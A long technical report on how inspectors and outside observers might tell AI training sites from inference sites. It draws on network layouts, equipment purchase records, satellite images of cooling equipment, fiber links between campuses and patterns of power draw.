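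The 8i uses a layout Google calls Boardfly. Four chips sit on a board, eight boards form a group, and optical switches connect 36 groups into a pod of up to 1,152 chips. With 1,024 active chips, data can reach any chip in at most seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of that size. Fewer hops reduce the delay when tokens travel between experts.

If the links are equally fast, however, Boardfly, the serving layout, has more than twice the cross-sectional bandwidth of a training torus of similar size. Each board has 16 external links and uses 11 of them within its group. That leaves five per board and 40 per group, enough for one link to each of the other 35 groups. Dividing a 36-group pod in half would cut 18 × 18, or 324, links between groups. This is about 0.56 per chip, compared with 0.25 for the torus.

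Google based Boardfly on the dragonfly, a supercomputer design in which tightly connected groups have direct links to one another. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) describes training a 34-billion-parameter model on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with a dragonfly network and one 200 Gb/s link per GPU. In tests, the model's developers did not find the topology to be a limiting factor.

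An inspector who finds Boardfly can conclude that the designers expected serving or post-training. Whether the site could also support a large training run depends on what connects the pods. Gupta and Mugazambi describe Virgo as a network for the 8t, but StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes the two chips as sharing a fabric. Tracing the cables that leave an 8i pod would settle the question for a particular site.

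### Documented serving deployments

The textbook *AI Data Center Network Design and Technologies* (Subramaniam, Styszynski and Tambakuwala, 2026) divides AI data centers into those for training and those for inference. In published accounts of working systems, the two differ greatly in how many accelerators work on one job, but often do not differ in the links that leave each server.

DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on NVIDIA H800 GPUs, the same type it had used to train V3. It used units of 32 GPUs to process prompts and units of 144 to generate answers. Huawei's engineers served R1 on CloudMatrix384, using 16 accelerators to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Reflection used the same 72-GPU racks, with the same links between them, for training Beam and for its main inference work.

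| System | Work | Accelerators per job | Links between servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 cluster | Pretraining | 16,384 | 400 Gb/s Ethernet |
| Beam | Pretraining | 6,144 | 400 Gb/s Ethernet |
| DeepSeek's service | Reading prompts | 32 | 400 Gb/s InfiniBand |
| DeepSeek's service | Writing answers | 144 | 400 Gb/s InfiniBand |
| CloudMatrix384 | Reading prompts | 16 | Scale-up network |
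| CloudMatrix384 | Writing answers | 160 | Scale-up network |

Network adapter speed is thus a poor test, and the upper layers of the network are more useful. An operator who only wanted to serve models could build fast groups of a few hundred accelerators and spend less on the network layers above them. *NetKV* (2026) models a serving cluster like this. The cluster is a multi-layer fat tree, but the bandwidth between two GPU instances falls from 25–100 Gb/s within a rack to 5–12 Gb/s between pods.

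Links that thin could still carry cached context from the machines that read prompts to those that write answers. In the previous section's example, DeepSeek-V3's cache left a 72-chip group at 51 GB/s, or just under 6 Gb/s per chip. Llama's gradient exchange, at 3 GB/s per GPU, needs about 24 Gb/s, only about four times as much. An inspector therefore has to measure the upper layers carefully to tell an adequate serving network from a barely adequate training network. A serving network built with generous spare capacity would have as much bandwidth as that training network.

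### What a missing back-end network rules out

A slow network between servers lengthens a large training run, and the delay grows with the number of chips. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated training Llama 3.1 405B on 128 to 4,096 GPUs, using 1,121 combinations of networks and ways to split the model across GPUs. Halving each server's bandwidth from 400 to 200 GB/s made no difference on up to 2,048 GPUs, but on 4,096 the best arrangement ran 1.64 times slower.

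Even the slower network in that simulation had several times the average bandwidth that Llama's gradients needed in Meta's run. The average is therefore a minimum, and a network that only just meets it will leave chips idle. The simulation also kept the batch size fixed, so adding GPUs left each one with less computation to overlap with the transfers. A larger batch would reduce the slowdown.

If a site has no back-end network, its accelerators must communicate over whatever else connects them, such as the front-end network. The AMD cluster's front-end network provides 200 Gb/s, or 25 GB/s, for each server. A server in Meta's run exchanged about 25 GB/s of gradients and updated weights on average, or 16 GB/s if the gradients had been 16-bit. A front-end network of that speed could just carry the average load if it kept its full speed through every layer and did almost nothing else. Training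 would be slow but possible. An inspector should therefore trace the front-end network to the top as well before concluding that a site cannot train a large model.

The size of the scale-up groups matters just as much. Google gives the peak speed of 9,600 TPU 8t chips as 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which implies about half that with 8-bit numbers. At 40% of the 8-bit speed, they could perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B in about 18 days without using Virgo. A CloudMatrix384 system, which has 384 accelerators, would need more than five years at 40% of the 8-bit speed implied by Huawei's published efficiency figures.

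The absence of a back-end network is thus strong evidence against training only when the scale-up groups are small and the front-end network is thin. Even then, it is evidence only about training within that site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests exempting facilities that cannot support large runs from closer monitoring, but warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together. It adds that even fairly small data centers may need monitoring if a state is trying to hide a run.

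### Sites that do both

Operators also use full back-end networks for inference. In CloudMatrix384, the accelerator-only network carries cached context during inference and also supports training across several systems. Si and colleagues describe a single communication library that Meta uses for both training and inference.

Some operators use the same machines for both training and inference. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's account of its service, in which every node serves users during the busy daytime hours and some nodes move to research and training at night, when demand falls. An inspector who visited at noon would find only inference, even though the same cabling is used for training at night.

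The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives two further examples. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining. In the later reinforcement learning run, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generated attempts for every GPU that trained, which on a fleet of about 10,500 means 1,600 to 2,100 training GPUs. Reflection resized the training group during the run without losing progress, so an inspector who recorded the split on one day could find a different one the next week.

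Cloud companies advertise systems that can handle both training and inference. Huawei presents CloudMatrix as a single infrastructure for training, inference, simulation and data analysis. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that the 8t and the 8i can both "run various workloads", although each is more efficient at the work it was designed for. Specialized chips may make it less attractive to switch a facility between training and inference, but they don't prevent it.

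### Links that can change after the visit

In some networks, software partly determines the layout. An optical circuit switch redirects beams of light from one fiber to another, so an operator can change the direct links between groups of chips without moving a cable. Google uses such switches to route around failed chips and to divide an 8t pod into slices of any size or shape. According to ServeTheHome, the 8i supports several topologies besides Boardfly.

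*MoSE* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network that switches between inference and training layouts. The network had 1,024 groups of accelerators, each with four optical links. For inference, most links ran directly between groups that processed prompts and groups that generated answers. For training, they connected groups at random across the whole site. The paper compared the layouts by adding up the congestion along each transfer's path, a rough substitute for transfer time.

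Using the training layout for inference made transfers of cached context about 11 times as costly, but using the inference layout for training raised the cost of training traffic by only about 30%. Finding such a site arranged for inference is therefore only weak evidence that it won't be used for training. The operator could switch layouts in software, or keep the inference layout and accept more congestion. Optical switches aren't evidence of training either, since *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) proposes them for generating answers.

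Rearranging links does not create new ones. In Yang and colleagues' network, 1,024 groups with four links each have 2,048 links in every possible layout. An inspector can therefore calculate an upper limit on bandwidth from the ports, whatever the layout on the day of the visit. The limit for each accelerator is the total speed of its group's optical links divided by the number of accelerators in the group. If that limit is too low for training, changing the software settings cannot raise it.

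Conventional switches need a similar calculation that counts every empty port as if it were in use. CloudMatrix384 has little room to grow by filling empty ports. Each switch chip in the upper layer of its scale-up network has 48 ports and connects to 48 servers, so a 49th server would require new switches. Meta, by contrast, designed its 2025 network so that new buildings could join over time.

Besides empty ports, an inspector should record unused network adapters in the servers, installed but unconnected fiber, and floor space with power for more switch racks. The adapters deserve the most attention. If every accelerator already has one, an operator can add a missing spine layer in the switch room without touching the servers. If the accelerators have none, the operator must open every server, which takes longer and is easier to notice. The inspector can separately count the plug-in optics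 at the ends of the cables, a number that also appears in purchase records.

If an operator has slowed a link in software, the inspector should count it at its full physical speed unless the inspector can lock the setting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeated access and security cameras, mainly to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. The same cameras could also show hardware changes to the network if they covered the switch racks and cable trays, where an operator would have to work to turn separate serving groups into one training network.

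## What switch, optics and cable purchases reveal

Outsiders cannot trace a site's cables, but they may be able to find out what its operator bought. Each layer of a back-end network uses a fixed number of switch ports per accelerator, and each end of an optical link needs an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. An observer can therefore make a rough guess at the network's structure by dividing the amount of equipment in an order by the number of accelerators.

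### Ports and transceivers per accelerator

By the formulas in the previous section, k²/2 and k³/4, switches with 64 ports can join 2,048 accelerators at full speed in two layers or 65,536 in three. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* counts 96 switches for the two-layer network and 5,120 for the three-layer one. *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) gives the general rule of three switch ports per connected machine in two layers and five in three. In two layers, each accelerator's link uses one port on a leaf switch, and the matching link upward uses a second port on the leaf and a third on a spine switch. A third layer adds one more link, with a port at each end.

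If every link is optical, each of those ports holds a transceiver, and so does the accelerator's own network adapter. That makes four transceivers per accelerator in a two-layer network and six in a three-layer one. Sevenfold oversubscription at the top layer, as in Meta's 2024 cluster, leaves a seventh of the top-layer links and reduces the three-layer count from six to about 4.3.

A site of separate racks with no back-end network needs far fewer transceivers. If each server of eight accelerators has one link to a two-layer front-end network, the site needs four transceivers per server, or half a transceiver per accelerator.

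| Layout | Switch ports per accelerator | Transceivers, all links optical | Transceivers, copper to the first switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end network only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two-layer back-end | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Three-layer back-end, 7:1 at the top | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Three-layer back-end, full speed | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The last column allows for copper cables, which *MixNet* (2025) describes as a cheaper choice for the short links between servers and the switch in their rack. Four transceivers per accelerator could therefore mean either two optical layers or three layers with copper at the bottom. The number of switch ports distinguishes the two, because using copper does not change it.

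The observer has to count ports at the speed of the accelerators' links, because the number of ports on a switch depends on how the operator configures it. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026), for example, assumes a switch that can have either 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second or 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second. Dividing the total capacity of the switches by the total speed of the accelerators' links is safer, because the result is three or five however the operator splits the ports.

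### A worked example

Suppose an operator has bought 16,384 accelerators with 800 Gb/s links for one site, along with 850 64-port switches and 71,000 transceivers of the same speed. That is 3.3 switch ports and 4.3 transceivers per accelerator. The observer has already excluded slower equipment as probably meant for the front-end network. Converge Digest reported market research from 2025 showing that most 800 Gb/s switches went to back-end networks, while 100 to 400 Gb/s switches made up more than two thirds of front-end sales.

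A full-speed three-layer network would need 1,280 switches and 98,304 transceivers. Copper could make up for the missing transceivers but not for the missing switches, so the observer can rule this layout out if the order is complete. Racks without a back-end network would need none of this equipment. At least three layouts remain:

- A three-layer network with 7:1 oversubscription at the top would use 842 switches and about 70,200 transceivers, and the few left over would be spares.
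- Eight unconnected groups of 2,048 accelerators would use 768 switches and 65,536 transceivers. The operator would then hold 11% extra switches and 8% extra transceivers.
- A single rail-only network with eight rails would use the same equipment as the eight groups. DeepSeek designed one of this size but deployed only about 2,000 GPUs.

The observer cannot tell from these numbers whether one training run could use the whole site. Even if the site were split into eight separate groups, it could still be used for training, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs.

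The same ambiguity now extends to the largest clusters. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that OpenAI and Microsoft have used to train frontier models. Each GPU's 800 Gb/s link splits into eight 100 Gb/s links, each leading to a separate parallel network. A switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can then serve as one with 512 ports at 100 Gb/s, so two layers of switches can join 131,072 GPUs. This design needs two thirds of the optics and three fifths of the switches that a three-layer network needs. It uses 6,144 switches, and 64 unconnected groups of 2,048 GPUs would use the same number of switches and transceivers. An observer would need the cable orders to tell the single network from the separate groups, because each of its links must split to reach eight switches.

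Some training systems need far less equipment than the table suggests. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) counts 6,144 optical modules, or 1.5 per chip, in a Google TPU v4 pod with 4,096 chips and 48 optical circuit switches. *Opus* (2026) proposes a back-end network that replaces all the ordinary switches with optical circuit switches and uses one transceiver per GPU.

An observer can also mistake modules in the scale-up network for evidence of a back-end network. *InfiniteHBD* lists 4,608 modules for a 576-GPU version of NVIDIA's rack system, all of them in the scale-up network. That is eight per GPU, more than a full three-layer back-end network requires, yet a site made up of such systems might have no back-end network. The observer therefore has to know which accelerators the operator bought before drawing conclusions from the count.

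### Who holds the records

Suppliers have the best records of these purchases, and many of them are Chinese. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that Chinese firms make two thirds of the world's optical transceivers. So China may be better placed to count the optics in American data centers than the United States is to count those in Chinese ones. US restrictions could change that, but the FCC's September 2026 rule did not list the main Chinese makers, according to Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*.

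Suppliers publish much vaguer information. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* reports that a customer committed to buy at least $1.5 billion of 800 Gb/s transceivers from the manufacturer AOI in 2027. At the $879 per module that *Opus* assumes, that would buy about 1.7 million modules, enough for 280,000 accelerators in full three-layer networks or 430,000 in two-layer ones. AOI did not name the customer or give the modules' type or range, so an outsider cannot even tell whether they will be used inside data centers.

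Customs agencies record equipment that crosses a border. Companies such as Panjiva resell some of these records, and Panjiva's *Cloud Network Technology USA Inc* lists more than 5,000 American shipments by date, supplier and importing company. The importer may be a manufacturer or distributor that sends the goods on to many sites. Distributors and installers are more likely to know the final address, but they have little reason to share it.

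To get around this, Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could adapt the US State Department's Blue Lantern program to critical AI components. The program checks the buyers and uses of exported defense equipment before and after shipment. Wasil and colleagues also propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare those reports with customs data. A state could use shell companies to evade the bank reports and make the equipment domestically to avoid customs checks.

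In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements, which are mainly about chips. Two included financial intelligence and two included detecting illegal trade in chips, but none of the paper's categories covers purchases of network equipment. An observer would also need to know how many accelerators each site has. They report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the total.

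Market analysts sell the most detailed estimates. SemiAnalysis' *AI Networking Model* covers the switches, transceivers and cables that large buyers such as Microsoft, Google and Meta use with each type of accelerator. Its analysts assume a network layout for each buyer, multiply by the number of accelerators deployed, and check the totals against sales across the market. Using these figures to infer a site's layout would therefore mostly return the layout the analysts assumed.

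Sales totals show how fast back-end networks are growing, but not whether they are used for training or inference. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) reports that sales of Ethernet switches for AI back-end networks more than tripled in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro Group found that back-end switch sales had passed front-end sales for the first time. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* explains that the back-end category includes networks for inference as well as training.

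A single site's optics purchases are also hard to detect in total shipments. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) puts shipments of modules of 400 Gb/s or faster at almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026, against just over 40 million in all of 2025. A full three-layer network for 65,536 accelerators would take about 390,000 modules, or 2% of that quarter's shipments.

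### Inferring purpose from purchases

There appears to be no published case of anyone using a site's switch or transceiver orders to work out whether it was for training or inference. The closest case concerns the fiber between sites. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros reported in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (September 2024) that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect several very large campuses and train models across them. Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training* describes evidence about such fiber, including permits to dig between particular data centers and more than $10 billion in contracts with fiber companies.

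Microsoft later confirmed in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that its Fairwater sites in different states work together to train new models. The fiber contracts were good evidence that the sites could do this. But the same network also supports Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so the contracts could not show how Microsoft would divide the sites' time between training and other work.

Equipment that connects buildings may distinguish training from inference better than equipment inside them, because copies of a model that serve separate users have little to send each other. Cignal AI linked a surge in shipments of 800ZR+ modules, a type of long-distance transceiver, to Meta's first large deployment of connections between data centers. Meta's Ohio cluster needed 2.1 million kilometers of fiber to make sites within a 10-kilometer radius work as one machine, according to @Scale (2026). An order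 of that size would be hard to hide, though in this case Meta disclosed the purpose itself.

Customs records can sometimes link equipment to a single site. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* cites US records of about 2,000 tons of Chinese transformers bought for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. But the transformers supply electricity, so xAI would need them for either training or inference.

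### Bulk orders, spares and built-in optics

Large companies often buy for many sites at once. Wallstreetcn reports that Google placed one order in April 2026 for 12 million optical modules to use with three generations of TPU. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* puts demand for high-speed optics about 30% above supply, a shortage that gives buyers good reason to order early and build up stock. An observer who sees only the company's total can calculate the average number of transceivers per accelerator, but that average could be the same for a company with one fully connected training site and several thinly connected inference sites as for a company with identical sites.

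Spare transceivers make purchases harder to interpret because the differences between layouts can be small. Patel and colleagues note that transceivers wear out quickly as they heat up and cool down, so operators need replacements. In the worked example, the oversubscribed network's top layer adds only 7% to the number of transceivers that eight separate groups would need. An observer could mistake that layer for a modest stock of spares, or the spares for a top layer.

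Co-packaged optics will make transceivers an even less reliable guide. In this design, manufacturers build the optical parts into the switch beside its main chip, so the switch needs no plug-in modules. If network adapters keep their plug-in modules, every back-end network will have one transceiver per accelerator, whether it has two layers of switches or three. Cignal AI expects operators to install a modest number of co-packaged ports in 2026 and tens of millions a year by 2030. An observer could instead count the switches, or the separate plug-in lasers that power many co-packaged designs. Cignal AI expects the market for these lasers to exceed $1.5 billion by 2030.

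Even a perfect count of switches, optics and cables would leave the buyer's intentions uncertain, because keeping the option of training open costs little. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates the cost of a network at $4,390 per accelerator for two layers and $7,500 for three, so a top layer with 7:1 oversubscription would add about $440 per accelerator. *Prospecting for Performance*, a 2025 brief by the research firm AvidThink, estimates that the systems in xAI's 100,000-GPU Colossus cost $3 billion to $4 billion, or $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU. For an operator that already wanted two layers for inference, adding a top layer like the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 would therefore cost 1% to 1.5% as much as its systems, and rail-only wiring would add nothing.

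Leaving out the back-end network saves much more, about 11% to 15% on the same figures. An operator that serves only models small enough to fit in its scale-up groups has a good reason to leave it out. An operator that buys one anyway probably expects to need it, though possibly for inference, as with DeepSeek's expert traffic.

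## What site size, contiguity and location show from outside

Purchase records often don't show where equipment will end up, but a satellite can photograph the site. The cooling equipment around a data center roughly indicates how much heat its chips produce, and so how many chips it holds, but doesn't directly show whether they are training a model or serving one.

### From cooling fans to chips

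Epoch AI compiles its catalog of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, a modern AI data center, unlike a warehouse or factory, has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Dividing the total capacity by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies gives the IT power, the electricity that the servers and network can use. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

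The number of chips is then

IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other IT equipment).

A site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips if each chip draws 1,000 watts and the overhead factor is 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for servers not made by NVIDIA. Epoch AI usually has to guess the chip type from what the owner was acquiring a few months earlier. It expresses the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

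The amount of computing a site gets from each megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gives 471 MW and 536,000 H100-equivalents for Meta's site in Ohio, which is 2.4 times as much computing per megawatt as at the Huawei site. An observer who assumed the Huawei site used NVIDIA chips would greatly overestimate its computing capacity.

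Permits and company documents help check these estimates. Applications for air-quality permits list generators and gas turbines, and may include blueprints and the owner's name. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Company announcements are less dependable than satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, with images of its site in Ajman. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August.

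In principle, a site's true cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those figures. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which gave an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

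Images can also show whether a building is running, but signs of heat don't distinguish training from serving, because busy chips give off heat during both. At Horinger, moving fans left colored traces in the pictures, and water vapor condensed above some of the cooling towers. In Ohio, infrared drone video showed bright roof vents on four Meta tents in a group of six, while the gas turbines beside them were running at about 69% of capacity.

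### How small a site can be and still show

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is well above the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported earlier in the year. The catalog favors the largest sites, so the capacity it misses is not necessarily hard to find. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share.

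Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite detection as reliable down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Their figure is based on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. The missed sites had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the study didn't test any sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

Small sites are hard to recognize because they can use ordinary cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit in 2,000 square meters, but its cooling towers or large chillers would look odd on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s, however, can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

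Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI found a group of these data centers in Mississippi by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana, a method that would not work for a secret site with a new design. Wasil and colleagues suggest an operator could hide a site's heat by pumping it into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

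Whether a limit of 10 MW is good enough depends on the training runs an agreement is meant to catch. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above a threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how many H100s could reach each threshold in 60 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, assuming one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Power | Large enough for reliable satellite detection? |
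|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 240 | 0.24 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,400 | 2.4 MW | No |
| 10²⁷ operations | 240,000 | 240 MW | Yes, unless concealed or split up |

### Clues to a site's purpose

Construction in identical blocks suits inference as well as training, so it doesn't show which one a site is for. Lockwood (2026), in *Meta's GB200 cluster*, describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GPUs in five buildings, each with 30 MW of power and four data halls. Uniform hardware helps training because the slowest machine holds up a synchronized job. For inference, each block can run its own copies of a model. Companies also repeat a design because it is quick to build.

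The shape of a building is better evidence of who owns it than of what it is used for. Meta's Prometheus shows that frontier work doesn't require uniform buildings. The site is a mix of weatherproof tents, rented halls and conventional data centers spread along a business park. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits this infrastructure with making Meta's Muse models possible.

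Distance from users is a weak clue as well. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip to a user 4,000 kilometers away takes about 40 milliseconds. At 67 tokens per second, the limit DeepSeek's engineers calculated for one of their networks, a model writes fewer than three tokens in that time. The delay occurs only once if the answer streams back as the model writes it. An operator can therefore put an inference site where land and power are cheap, which is also where it would put a training site.

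Legal requirements give operators a stronger reason to place inference near users, because customers in regulated industries often have to keep their data in a particular country or region. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic's deal with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Europe and Asia. A site in a region with such requirements is more likely to serve users than its size alone would suggest, but a remote location doesn't make a site more likely to be for training.

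Spare generators and uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that take over when the grid fails) seem to be more promising clues. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint after a power cut, whereas inference users notice an outage at once. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a Fairwater site near Atlanta whose GPUs have no on-site generation, no uninterruptible supply and no duplicate power feeds. An outsider might reasonably take that as a sign of training.

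Microsoft's other reasons for omitting the backup equipment are that the local grid provides power 99.99% of the time, which is less than an hour of outages a year, and that the omission saved money and construction time. Microsoft also says the Fairwater design serves both frontier training and inference for customers around the world. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at full load, so missing generators may indicate a site's size more than its purpose.

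Batteries are also ambiguous evidence, because an image does not show whether they smooth power swings or serve as ordinary backup. Microsoft has developed on-site energy storage to smooth the swings that large jobs cause, and storage used this way would be better evidence of training than a lack of generators.

A single contiguous campus is a better clue to training, because training benefits from short cables. Microsoft built its Atlanta site on two stories partly to bring the racks closer together. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and larger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

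Colossus 1 in Memphis shows how quickly the use of such a campus can change. The Federation of American Scientists' study describes it as one of the largest AI training clusters in operation. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, and SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) states that the purpose is to add capacity for Claude subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that the site has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Switching these GPUs from training to inference requires no change to the buildings or cooling that a satellite could photograph.

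A campus can also have several users at once. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the owner, SpaceXAI, as users of the larger site nearby. A single entry in the catalog may also cover several separate machines, because Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network joins them.

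### Training across several campuses

Contiguity is also becoming a less useful clue because developers now train models across separate sites. Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centers, but doesn't give the distances between them. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) describes networking across regions as a goal of Google and of the equipment makers Cisco and Marvell.

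Operators spread across several sites mainly because one place cannot supply enough land and power. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) explains that the company's planned clusters had outgrown its existing campuses, even counting undeveloped land next to them. Meta began looking for more sites as close to those campuses as possible, because delay between GPUs reduces performance.

Distance determines what equipment the links need. Meta uses simple optical modules for up to about 3 kilometers and longer-range ones for up to 10. Beyond that, it sends 64 signals at different wavelengths through each pair of fibers, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 51.2 terabits per second. Links longer than 150 kilometers also need amplifier stations along the route, which Meta expects to be large enough to require planning permits.

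Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives the capacity between a pair of regions as 16 to 48 petabits per second. That would take about 310 to 940 pairs of fibers at 51.2 terabits per second each, or 20,000 to 60,000 pairs without multiplexing. Meta typically oversubscribes the connection between each building's network and the layer that joins the buildings by about 4.5 to 1, less than the 7 to 1 at the top of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1.

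Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta work together on training over a dedicated fiber network. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft does not name any model trained this way or give the link's capacity. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to cover the distance, a very small part of a training step that lasts several seconds.

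Smaller companies can now buy a similar arrangement. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents GPUs in two data centers 83 kilometers apart as one cluster. The link uses 12 strands of dark fiber, fiber that a customer leases and connects to its own equipment.

Fiber links between sites may leave visible evidence. Meta writes that it usually has to lay new fiber between its sites, and an observer could look for the trenches, permits and amplifier stations. Hundreds of new fiber pairs between two AI sites would be good evidence that their owner wants them to work as one machine.

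A lack of digging for new fiber is much weaker evidence against training across campuses than digging is for it. If each campus first adds up its own gradients, only one set has to travel between campuses in each direction. For a 671-billion-parameter model, that set is 1.34 terabytes, which a single pair of fibers like Meta's could carry in about 0.2 seconds. An operator could lease that pair, as WhiteFibre's customers in effect do, or already own it. Microsoft built part of its AI network from fiber it had acquired years earlier.

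### How sure an outsider can be

An outsider can be highly confident that a large AI data center exists if images show its cooling equipment, permits or filings agree with the images, and nobody has tried to hide it. Estimates of the number of chips are less certain, but they are probably accurate to within a factor of two when the observer knows the type of chip.

A site this large usually has enough computing power to train a frontier model. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, Horinger could perform in a week the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 13 days. Images cannot confirm that a network joins the chips, so whether the site could train such a model is a matter of probability. A network is a reasonable guess at sites of this size, because it is a small part of the total cost and makes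 the site useful for more kinds of work. It is more likely still if the owner describes the site as a single cluster.

An outsider can seldom say confidently that a site is training a model now. Epoch AI often cannot find out who uses a data center, because rental agreements are secret, and even knowing the user would reveal little about what the site is doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing power went to final runs, so a guess that a given OpenAI site was training the company's next model would usually have been wrong.

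## What power draw shows, from the chip to the facility meter

A satellite image can show that a data center is running, but its power draw may also show something about what its chips are computing. In synchronized training, thousands of accelerators work and pause together, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference for users does not normally produce. A meter can record this rhythm without access to the model, the data or users' requests. It has to take readings often enough and sit where batteries and other equipment have not already smoothed the power.

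### Why training makes power pulse

In each training step, accelerators run near full power while computing and draw much less while communicating to combine their gradients. Every copy of the model waits for the same exchange, so the dips coincide across the cluster. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. An H100 can cut its power draw by that 80% almost instantly.

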